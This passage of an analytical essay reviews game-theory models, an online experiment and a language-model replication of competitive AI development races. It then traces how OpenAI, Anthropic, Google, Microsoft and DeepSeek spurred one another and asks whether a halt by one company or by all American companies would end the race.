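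Roussel and colleagues consider two states choosing between a moratorium on superintelligence and a race. Unlike the worked game, their analysis allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of victory. It also allows for the possibility that a lone racer doesn't win, or that one state starts ahead.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is technological uncertainty, or how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. The probability is one half with no lead and rises as the lead grows, but a given lead matters less when σ is large.

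In this model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. With σ at 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses also multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5, so an evenly matched state that races alone wins about 82 percent of the time. The catastrophe happens only if the winner raced. A state that pauses alone still has some chance of winning, so it can reduce the overall danger, in this case from 15 percent to about 12, whereas pausing alone reduced nothing in the worked game.

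There are two thresholds for C. Above the first, a state does best by pausing if its rival also pauses, and above the second, it does best by pausing even if its rival races. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these values.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses, above | Pause even if the rival races, above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
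| 1 | 0.2 | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the two thresholds is Trust, their version of the assurance game. Above the second is Safe Harmony, where each state pauses in its own interest and needs no assurance that the other will. Both thresholds fall when losing the race would be less terrible and when the states are less sure that sprinting would win it.

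A large lead creates a fourth possibility, called Subversion. Suppose that W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time at equal speeds. Once C passes about 1.4, the leader will pause whatever its rival does, because it has a good chance of winning anyway and a catastrophe is the main thing that could go wrong. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader is justified in complaining that its rival is reckless, but speeding up would be the wrong response even by the leader's own standards.

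Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging, which would move the world towards Trust. They cite open letters, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. This evidence suggests that people are worried, but it doesn't show how any government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat. President Trump's rejection of a slowdown suggests that at least one government weighs defeat heavily.

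W also depends partly on perception, and the people in the race can raise it by what they say. In the worked game with C at 3.5, the developers are in an assurance game as long as they believe a safe loser still gets 0.2. If someone persuades them that the loser gets nothing, W rises to 1, the threshold rises from 3 to 4, and they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Warnings that whoever comes second will lose everything can therefore help cause the race they describe, even if nobody builds anything faster.

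The model leaves out a good deal, as its authors acknowledge. The states choose only once, each acts as a single person, and the race ends when one of them builds superintelligence. The only downside of a pause is losing the advantage over the rival, since somebody still wins. A real moratorium might delay the benefits for years, and a government that cared about the delay would need a higher C to agree.

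### Why greater danger might not slow the race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches a much gloomier conclusion. Tan considers two players who are close to being able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could perform all human cognitive tasks. Each must decide whether to deploy it first.

Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and π the probability that it turns out safe. If it is safe, the player that deploys first gets most of the value and the follower gets a share S. If it isn't, both players lose D.

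- **Leader:** (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Follower:** SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys when leading has a higher payoff than following. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out. The player therefore deploys whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

A player with no rival would wait to deploy until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), the point at which deployment is worth the risk. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

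Suppose the follower gets nothing, deployment costs 1, and the chance of safety is 0.9. Competing players deploy once V passes 1.1. A player with no rival would wait until V reached 2.2 if D is 10, or 12.2 if D is 100. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of V in which competitors deploy against their own interests.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive. The prospect of war therefore discourages only striking, and a more terrible war is a stronger deterrent. In the AGI race, holding back gives no protection from a rival's mistake.

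C also cancels out in the worked game when the rival races. The payoff from racing is then 0.36 higher than from pausing, whether C is 1 or 4. C affects the choice only if the rival might pause. Tan makes the same point when comparing this model with one from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In RAND's model, players choose before the race begins, and cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan starts with the race under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given.

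So the result depends heavily on what a rival would do if a developer held back. If the rival would deploy at the same moment with the same chance of catastrophe, holding back achieves nothing and D cancels. But if the rival would use the extra time for another year of safety work, that chance would fall, and the benefit of holding back would grow with D. Alder and Birch each hurried partly because the other was hurrying, so taking the rival's speed as given leaves out each developer's own contribution to it.

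Developers who trust themselves more than their rivals have an even stronger reason to race. If a player thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8, the catastrophe term no longer cancels out. Going first seems to the player to prevent some of the danger, which adds D × (0.9 − 0.8) to the reward for leading. Tan calls this the saviour premium. With D at 10, the premium is 1, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would race even for a system with no commercial value. A larger D would make it want to race even more.

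The directors of Alder and Birch each felt this way about the other. At least one of them must have been wrong, but the more each feared a catastrophe, the stronger their reason to hurry seemed. This may be the model's most useful result, because it explains how sincere concern about AI can speed up a race without anyone ignoring the danger.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs rather than asking players to be more careful. Guaranteeing the follower a quarter of the prize would double the value at which competing players deploy, and guaranteeing half would remove any reason to go first. A regulator could also require developers to deposit money they would lose if they deployed without independent safety certification. To correct the problem fully, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of global ruin. Tan accepts that nobody could pay that, but a smaller deposit would still help.

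### When firms can respond to each other

After Amodei and other company heads had called for a slower pace, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a longer race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any time, anywhere from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, somewhat slower than the firms' maximum. There is no danger while the leading firm's capabilities stay behind safety research. Once they pull ahead, the danger can grow with the distance, and a disaster would end both firms' profits.

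A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a number, the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing ahead. If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable but unrestrained racing isn't.

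With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, just inside the middle range. A firm with a small lead considers slowing to a safe pace until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both do better than they would by racing. If the rival never slows, the leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profits, compared with 0.3448 for racing straight away, and that small loss is enough to keep it racing.

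In this model, greater danger can give the leading firm a reason to slow down. Danger depends on the more advanced firm, so a leader that slows to the pace of safety research makes both firms safer until the other catches up, an effect that Tan's model rules out. If the danger is great enough, that safer period is worth having even if the rival never slows down. But when the two firms are level and one keeps racing, the other can't reduce the danger by stopping, and the model gives much the same answer as Tan's.

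Delaying restraint can also make it impossible. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader whose systems are already far ahead of safety research keeps racing, because those systems would remain dangerous throughout a pause and safety research would take too long to catch up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In another version of the model, neither firm can see the other's progress until the other deploys a system. The longer that takes, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds. So in part of the middle range, pacing works only if the delay is short enough.

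*Racing to the Precipice* (2016) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about information. According to Roussel and colleagues, it found that knowing too much about a rival's progress could increase the danger. The two findings are probably compatible. In the 2016 model, each firm chooses once, so learning that the race is close can only tempt it to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose repeatedly, so each can watch for cheating and respond to it. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while AGI is a long way off, but thinks it could set off a final sprint when a lagging player learns that its rival is nearly finished.

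### What more competitors do

Most of these models have two players, but there are more than two frontier developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines what happens as more firms enter the race. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

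Adding firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, even if the industry's total resources stay the same, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Splitting one large company into several smaller ones, with its computers and staff divided among them, would therefore raise the danger.

A firm can expect to gain by reaching AGI only while the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the one that gets there. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This resembles Tan's cancellation, except that the cause is the number of firms. According to the article, this may explain why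 some company leaders warn about AI while building it.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the danger once AGI arrives depends on the same cutoff. More resources lower the danger when there are few firms, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, and raise it when there are many. Limits on computing power, which many people propose as a safety measure, could therefore backfire in an industry with few competitors.

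A company that joins the race because others are racing adds to the pressure on them, but its overall effect depends on how it behaves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project that put safety first could improve matters, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. A firm that could convincingly commit to a slower pace should also lead its competitors to slow down. So a company might reduce the danger by entering, but only if its rivals believed it would stay cautious once it had a chance of winning.

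### An experiment with people

The models assume that players calculate their best move. To see what people actually do, Fernández Domingos and Han ran an online race between pairs of paid volunteers, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, and then could see each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk.

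A safe choice moved a player's company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

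The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were level. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who came second faced no setback and kept their earnings.

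Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to make unsafe choices less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's general appetite for risk to predict their choices. Instead, unsafe choices were about equally common at both levels, and a standard test of risk preferences did not predict what people chose. The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent later.

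The payoffs suggest one reason why the maximum risk made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses safe. The other can win the whole prize with a single unsafe choice, which brings a setback risk of only 10 percent even when the maximum is 90. A player who does this can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both play safe throughout and split the prize. But if both players reason this way, neither gets ahead with one unsafe choice, and each has a reason to make another. Two players who chose unsafe in every round could expect 27 units each with a maximum risk of 60 percent and only 7 with a maximum of 90.

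The researchers analysed how choices followed one another in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. When the race was level and a player had last chosen safe, the player's odds of choosing unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

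The paper's title emphasises falling behind, but the evidence for that is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, players who were further ahead made fewer unsafe choices. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also depended on what the player had done in the previous round.

The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The findings also don't establish that one player's move caused the next, because earlier events in the race influenced both moves. A pair that competed hard from the start would show the same pattern.

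Even so, the result fits the story of Alder and Birch fairly well. A rival's unsafe choice made the other player more likely to lose but didn't put them in danger, since setbacks hit only a winner who had taken risks. Players seem to have been responding to the prospect of losing, and those who responded with an unsafe choice gave their rivals the same reason to hurry.

Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. When they assumed that success strongly influenced which strategies were imitated, the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10 percent was to choose unsafe every time. At 60 percent it was to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent it was to start safe and then copy the rival. The model matched the volunteers' choices best when it included a lot of random behaviour, so it illustrates how copying can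 sustain a race better than it explains what the volunteers did.

### The same race with language models

In August 2026, a group that included both researchers repeated the race with AI systems as the players. The group tested seven language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, in races with two to five companies (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*).

Researchers first checked whether the models could follow the game by asking them 41 short questions about its rules, scores and payoffs. Models could repeat the rules well and still do badly at keeping track of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic could change its later choices, and so could relabeling the two options without changing the game.

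The language models did not all play the same way. Two with similar overall rates of unsafe choices could respond quite differently to a rival's last move or to being behind. Unsafe play also did not rise steadily with the number of companies, although the theoretical model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues might suggest it would. This does little to refute the theory, because the result depends on the particular language models and instructions, and a player that loses track of the score isn't a good test of a theory about calculating firms. The repeat experiment is better evidence of the risks of using language models as stand-ins for people than of how people or companies race.

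### From toy payoffs to companies

A bad decision cost the volunteers only some experimental money, whereas the head of an AI company answers to investors, employees and regulators, and might be risking other people's lives. Higher stakes could make executives more careful, or they could make defeat seem unbearable. The volunteers also came mainly from a general online pool (44 percent were South African and 11 percent Polish), while people who run AI companies have chosen to enter a race and have already done well in it.

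The volunteers also saw every move their rivals made, which companies don't, so they never had to act on a rumour as Alder's director did. But they couldn't negotiate, publish a safety plan, or ask a regulator to bind both sides, as companies can. The experiment therefore can't show that people would fail to use those options if they had them.

The experiment also lacked a shared danger. A setback ruined only the player who had taken the risks, and two unsafe players earned more in each round than two safe ones. An AI catastrophe would harm rivals and the public as well. The experiment therefore can't settle the dispute between Tan and the others about whether a shared danger slows a race.

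The theoretical models have a similar weakness, since the modelers had to choose the payoffs. Roussel and colleagues can say that evenly matched states should pause above a certain value of C, but nobody has measured C for a government or a company. Two developers could behave identically in a race even if one would stop as soon as its rivals did and the other would use their pause to get ahead. A developer's response when a rival slows down would be much better evidence of its preferences than its behavior while everyone is racing.

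## Did the developers start the race, and would it continue without them?

AI developers entered the race one at a time, although researchers who model such a race usually start with the competitors already in place. Court exhibits, company posts and later reporting record the reasons many of these developers gave for joining. Most cited a company already in the race, and several then became the next company's reason to join or speed up.

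### An answer to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked what Musk thought of starting a "Manhattan Project for AI". OpenAI launched that December. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

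In two sentences of his email, Altman goes from predicting that nobody can stop AI to discussing who should build it, and he gives no argument for the prediction. He promised to support regulation, but a month later he suggested holding back a letter about it until the new laboratory was under way.

Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, one of Google's founders, called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life-forms (Fortune, 2026). He was recalling a private conversation from 2015 in a case he had brought himself, so the anecdote should be treated with some caution, but his old emails leave little doubt that he feared DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He put the chance that it would create "a deep mind" within two or three years at probably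 more than 10 percent, though perhaps not more than 50. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, replied the same day that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. He was right about the next three years. Musk's rule may be sensible for one company deciding how hard to try, but if every company follows it, each will be trying to outrun rivals it believes are faster than they really are.

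The emails show one immediate effect of OpenAI's launch on competition, which was to raise pay. On the day of the launch, Altman wrote that he had just heard DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Musk had already told the founders to announce a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. This is evidence of what OpenAI's founders believed about DeepMind, but it doesn't show whether DeepMind's research went any faster.

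Competition for staff also affected what OpenAI published. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that openly publishing AI research could make the world more dangerous. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment. OpenAI was therefore publishing work that its rivals could use, partly to win researchers from them.

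In an email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed a safeguard in the form of bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Such a rule might stop one laboratory from releasing something dangerous, but it could not reduce the effect of a new, well-funded laboratory on everyone else.

### Microsoft and Anthropic join

Microsoft joined the race through OpenAI. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about competitors' progress in AI. Confino (2024) describes the four-page message as an account of Microsoft falling drastically behind. In the exchange, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), Scott wrote about the scale of ambition at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory. Nadella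 forwarded the email to a colleague to explain "why I want us to do this", apparently meaning a deal with OpenAI. OpenAI, which Altman had proposed as an alternative to Google, was now both one of the competitors that worried Microsoft and its means of catching up with the others.

By 2020 OpenAI had signed a $1 billion deal with Microsoft, and its vice president for research, Dario Amodei, was discussing with colleagues whether to leave. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that Amodei and six senior staff resigned late in 2020 and founded Anthropic early in 2021. Amodei attributed the decision to trust and shared values. One person who spoke to him at the time said Amodei distrusted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

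Anthropic's public case for building powerful models was that safety researchers need the most capable systems to work on, not that a worse company would otherwise win. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how their methods hold up as models grow. It added that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models. The company acknowledged that research done for safety's sake might speed up the release of dangerous technology, and said it must make every effort to avoid that.

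Parts of this argument would hold even if Anthropic had no rivals, because a laboratory needs near-human systems in order to study them. But Anthropic also warned against leaving careful researchers with systems "far behind the frontier". A company that wants to stay near the frontier has to speed up when its rivals do, and its own models can then become part of the frontier that others try to stay near.

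Anthropic's founders had already done a good deal to advance AI. Several of them developed the scaling laws, which showed that AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, and the same team led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Anyone with enough money could use the scaling laws to estimate roughly what it would buy. Amodei made a similar point to Perrigo, saying that the technology is built from simple components and that anyone who can pay can build it.

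### Two weeks to ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. According to Perrigo, Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months after his decision, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway.

Anthropic may still have helped to start the race. According to a June 2026 Reuters report, republished by Inside Retail, OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told his staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

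This is very close to what happened to Alder's director, except that the rumour was half true, since Anthropic had a chatbot but was holding it back. Its restraint could have calmed OpenAI only if OpenAI had known about it and believed it would last. The account comes from unnamed people who spoke more than three years later, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so it may not be quite right. If it is, the rumour brought ChatGPT's release forward by about three and a half months, though OpenAI was building a chatbot in any case.

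On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small language model that people could run on their own computers, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". (Stability AI was known for a free image generator.) In the email, which became a trial exhibit and is quoted by Willison (2026), he said that such a release would help discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. He evidently believed that moving first could slow rivals down, but ChatGPT sped them up.

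### Code red

Google already had a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT, called LaMDA, but had offered it to only a few people. According to a January 2023 New York Times report, republished by the Deccan Herald, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red" and inviting the company's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to return and review its plans. A panel of executives met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023.

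Google's plans made accuracy and safety priorities for its search chatbot. They set a lower bar for other products, where Google would try to curb hateful and misleading output rather than prevent it. The report doesn't establish that Google would have set a higher bar without ChatGPT, although the timing makes that easy to suspect.

Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023 (Bove, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, 2023). The next day Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, and Nadella said "the race starts today", according to an article reposted by Pollack Media. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, later called the competition "a race to the bottom".

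Altman had proposed a laboratory because of Google, and Microsoft had backed it partly because of Google. By then Google was hurrying because of both of them. It was mainly protecting its search business, which brought in $149 billion, and Microsoft was trying to take some of that revenue. Both companies had commercial reasons to compete that didn't depend on a theory about who could be trusted with powerful AI.

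Anthropic released Claude a few months after ChatGPT, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. That policy depended on another company moving first. A year later Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable publicly available system. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats a charge that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier, and never clearly admitted changing that policy. The charge rests largely on people's memories of private conversations. The 2023 statement said that Anthropic would try not to accelerate dangerous deployment, which is a weaker promise than not pushing the frontier.

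Since then, each company has responded to the other's advances. Reuters reports that around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. When Anthropic released a powerful update to its coding tool in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own.

### DeepSeek and the American response

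OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But competitors could see that the approach worked, which had been the main uncertainty. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable reasoning model. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) use this episode to argue that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too, instead of widening its lead.

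DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had followed an American one, and American companies then treated its success as a reason to go faster. Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it, though DeepSeek had built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's own published model, Llama. Altman said publicly that OpenAI would bring some of its releases forward.

Politicians were already talking this way, so DeepSeek was not responsible for all of it. President Trump rescinded the previous administration's safety reporting requirements as one of his first acts in office, in the same month that R1 appeared, which is too early for the decision to have been a considered response to it. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden American developers with European-style rules. That July, the White House called its plan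 "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson worry that such talk can be self-fulfilling, because each country sees the other's spending as evidence of hostile intent.

### Whose fault is the race?

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, said of AI companies in March 2026, "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place" (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*). He mainly faults them over regulation, saying that they stalled any broad and meaningful rules for years and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

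No company answered him in the article, but Amodei had already outlined a reply. He told Perrigo in 2024 that the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes them for acting responsibly, which he compared to a prisoner's dilemma. He wanted to "change the ecosystem so there is no prisoner's dilemma". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has similarly warned about "race conditions" and called for global cooperation. On this view, the incentives are at fault, and a company that ignored them would lose.

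Tegmark partly agrees, since he also says that all the laboratories "succumb to the incentives". He disagrees with the companies about who could have changed those incentives. Law is the usual way out of a prisoner's dilemma, and the companies that hurried in late 2022 and early 2023 were all American or American-owned. American law could have required OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google to test their chatbots for another six months without a treaty with China. Altman's decision in 2015 to put the laboratory ahead of the letter on regulation also fits Tegmark's account.

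The charge is harder to sustain against some companies than others. Amodei testified to the US Senate in July 2023 that AI systems able to cause large-scale destruction could exist as soon as 2025. Anthropic also hoped that its promise to withhold insufficiently safe models would lead to binding rules. Critics suspected it of wanting rules that would favour large companies, which Amodei denied. The testimony doesn't settle the matter, because a company can favour regulation in general and still resist a particular bill, but it is evidence against the claim that nobody in the industry asked for rules.

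Governments also had a choice, although companies promoted the idea that the race was inevitable. The AI Now Institute describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as the industry's "chief enabler", supplying investment and declining to regulate. The institute argues that talk of artificial general intelligence made it seem that some company was bound to build it and that officials could only watch.

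The developers bear a large share of the blame for the race, though some bear more than others. They chose to enter it, several hurried because of one another, and at least one hurried because of a misleading rumour. But no single company's decision explains the whole race. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and much of the later money came from companies that wanted to sell search and software.

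### If one company stopped

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude is the closest thing to an experiment on whether the race would continue without one developer. A leading laboratory withheld a new kind of product, and a rival released a similar one within months. If any one frontier developer halted completely today, others would probably soon fill the gap, since Arbel and Tokson observe that the laboratories change places at the top of the rankings almost every month.

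The race would go on without any one company, though perhaps more slowly. If the Reuters account is right, OpenAI would have released a chatbot around March 2023 even without any rumour about Claude. Without ChatGPT, Google might have kept LaMDA from the public for much longer, though nobody knows how long. A company seems to affect the pace most when it shows that something works, or that people will use it, because competitors then stop hesitating.

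How much blame a company deserves for work that others would have done anyway is a separate question, and a difference of a few months may still affect the answer.

### If every American company stopped

A halt by all the American companies is a harder case. Whether AI would keep advancing at the same speed depends on whether the remaining developers are racing independently or following a leader, and followers can look just as fast while they still have a leader.

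Suppose a leading laboratory releases a more powerful system every twelve months and a follower matches each one four months later. The leader stops after its release in month 12, and the follower matches that system in month 16. We can't tell from the four-month gap whether the follower will then go on to build more powerful systems.

| What the follower can do alone | Next advance | Delay caused by the leader's halt |
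|---|---|---|
| Develop new systems as fast as the leader did | Month 28 | 4 months |
| Develop them at half that speed | Month 40 | 16 months |
| Only copy | Never | Permanent |

The leader would have made that next advance in month 24. The halt ends the race if the follower can only copy, but if the follower is really independent, the halt hardly helps and the leader loses its place.

The evidence is mixed on whether Chinese developers could keep advancing without American ones. One sign of dependence is that they have copied from American models. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. They did this to distil the models, which means training their own models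 on the answers. Developers can't distil a model that nobody has built, so if the leading developers halted, this source of progress would end once the followers had caught up.

But Chinese developers do more than copy. Arbel and Tokson also argue that o1 shifted the contest from computing power, where American companies had a large advantage, towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. DeepSeek built R1 even though OpenAI had kept its methods largely secret. After a halt, Chinese developers would still have everything already published and the models they have copied. They would probably slow down, though it is hard to say by how much, and nothing in the record suggests that they would stop.

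### How large is the lead?

The four months between the releases of o1 and R1 are the best-known measure of China's lag. They also measure the lag of open-weight models, because DeepSeek published R1's weights. But this is one pair of models from the winter of 2024–25, and the gap probably differs for other abilities and at other times. Release dates are also a rough guide, since a company may finish a model long before releasing it.

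American developers still believed they were ahead in September 2026. Amodei argued that month that companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. Bauschard (*The Race to What?*, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories or better defences against cyberattack. He reports estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though the counts depend on how a data centre is defined.

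Amodei's limit also depends on China racing independently. Suppose American companies are four months ahead and drop to half speed. If Chinese companies keep going at the full American pace, they will catch up in eight months, so the lead limits how long the slowdown can last. But if they can manage only half that pace without new American work to follow, they will never catch up, and the American companies could stay at half speed for as long as they liked. For planning a slowdown, it could be more useful to find out how much Chinese progress depends on American progress than to measure the gap again.

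Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades because rivals can't easily copy factories and manufacturing skill. AI also depends on advanced chips, so halting software development while keeping chip controls might hold followers back for some time. Amodei's own proposal relies on such controls.

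Amodei makes the main argument for the opposite view, that self-improving AI may let the leader pull away. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns usually diminish and because factories and electricity would still limit growth. If they are right, a follower that starts the same process a few months later will catch up, but if they are wrong, a leader that pauses even briefly may give up a lead it can't regain. Much of the disagreement about slowing down depends on whether the leader would pull away, and companies' past behaviour can't settle that.

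### Is China running the same race?

Amodei's warning about authoritarian states concerns what China could do with a lead. So does Vice President Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." What China could do with a lead is a separate question from whether its government is trying to build AI more capable than any human as fast as it can.

There is some evidence that Chinese companies are racing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company aims to build artificial general intelligence, and the alleged distillation campaigns suggest that several firms care a great deal about keeping up. Chinese companies also compete with one another, so some might keep racing even if Beijing didn't tell them to, much as Google and Microsoft raced without instruction from Washington.

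The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. A state with those priorities would still pay for stronger models, but it would have less reason to risk building a system nobody could control in order to be first. Public plans are weak evidence either way, since a government with a secret crash programme probably wouldn't announce it. China's leaders might also change their minds if American companies seemed about to succeed. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report from FP Analytics warning that Beijing could then move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt the American effort, before the advantage became permanent.

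Chinese companies are probably trying to catch up with the American frontier, but it is much less certain that their government would race past it alone. The Global Times responded to Amodei's proposed slowdown with distrust of American motives, but that response didn't show what China would do if the Americans slowed down first.

### Rivals who were not racing

The Manhattan Project, which Altman took as his model in 2015, began as a race against a German bomb. *Are you really in a race?*, a forum essay based mainly on books by Richard Rhodes and Daniel Ellsberg, retells the story as a warning to people who work on AI. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in favour of an American atomic project. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom,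 and Szilard and his colleagues feared that Hitler would get a bomb before anyone else.

The Nazi government considered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb but decided against it in June 1942. Its advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist on the German project, also couldn't rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Roosevelt had approved the American programme eight months earlier. At its peak, that programme took 0.4 percent of US annual output.

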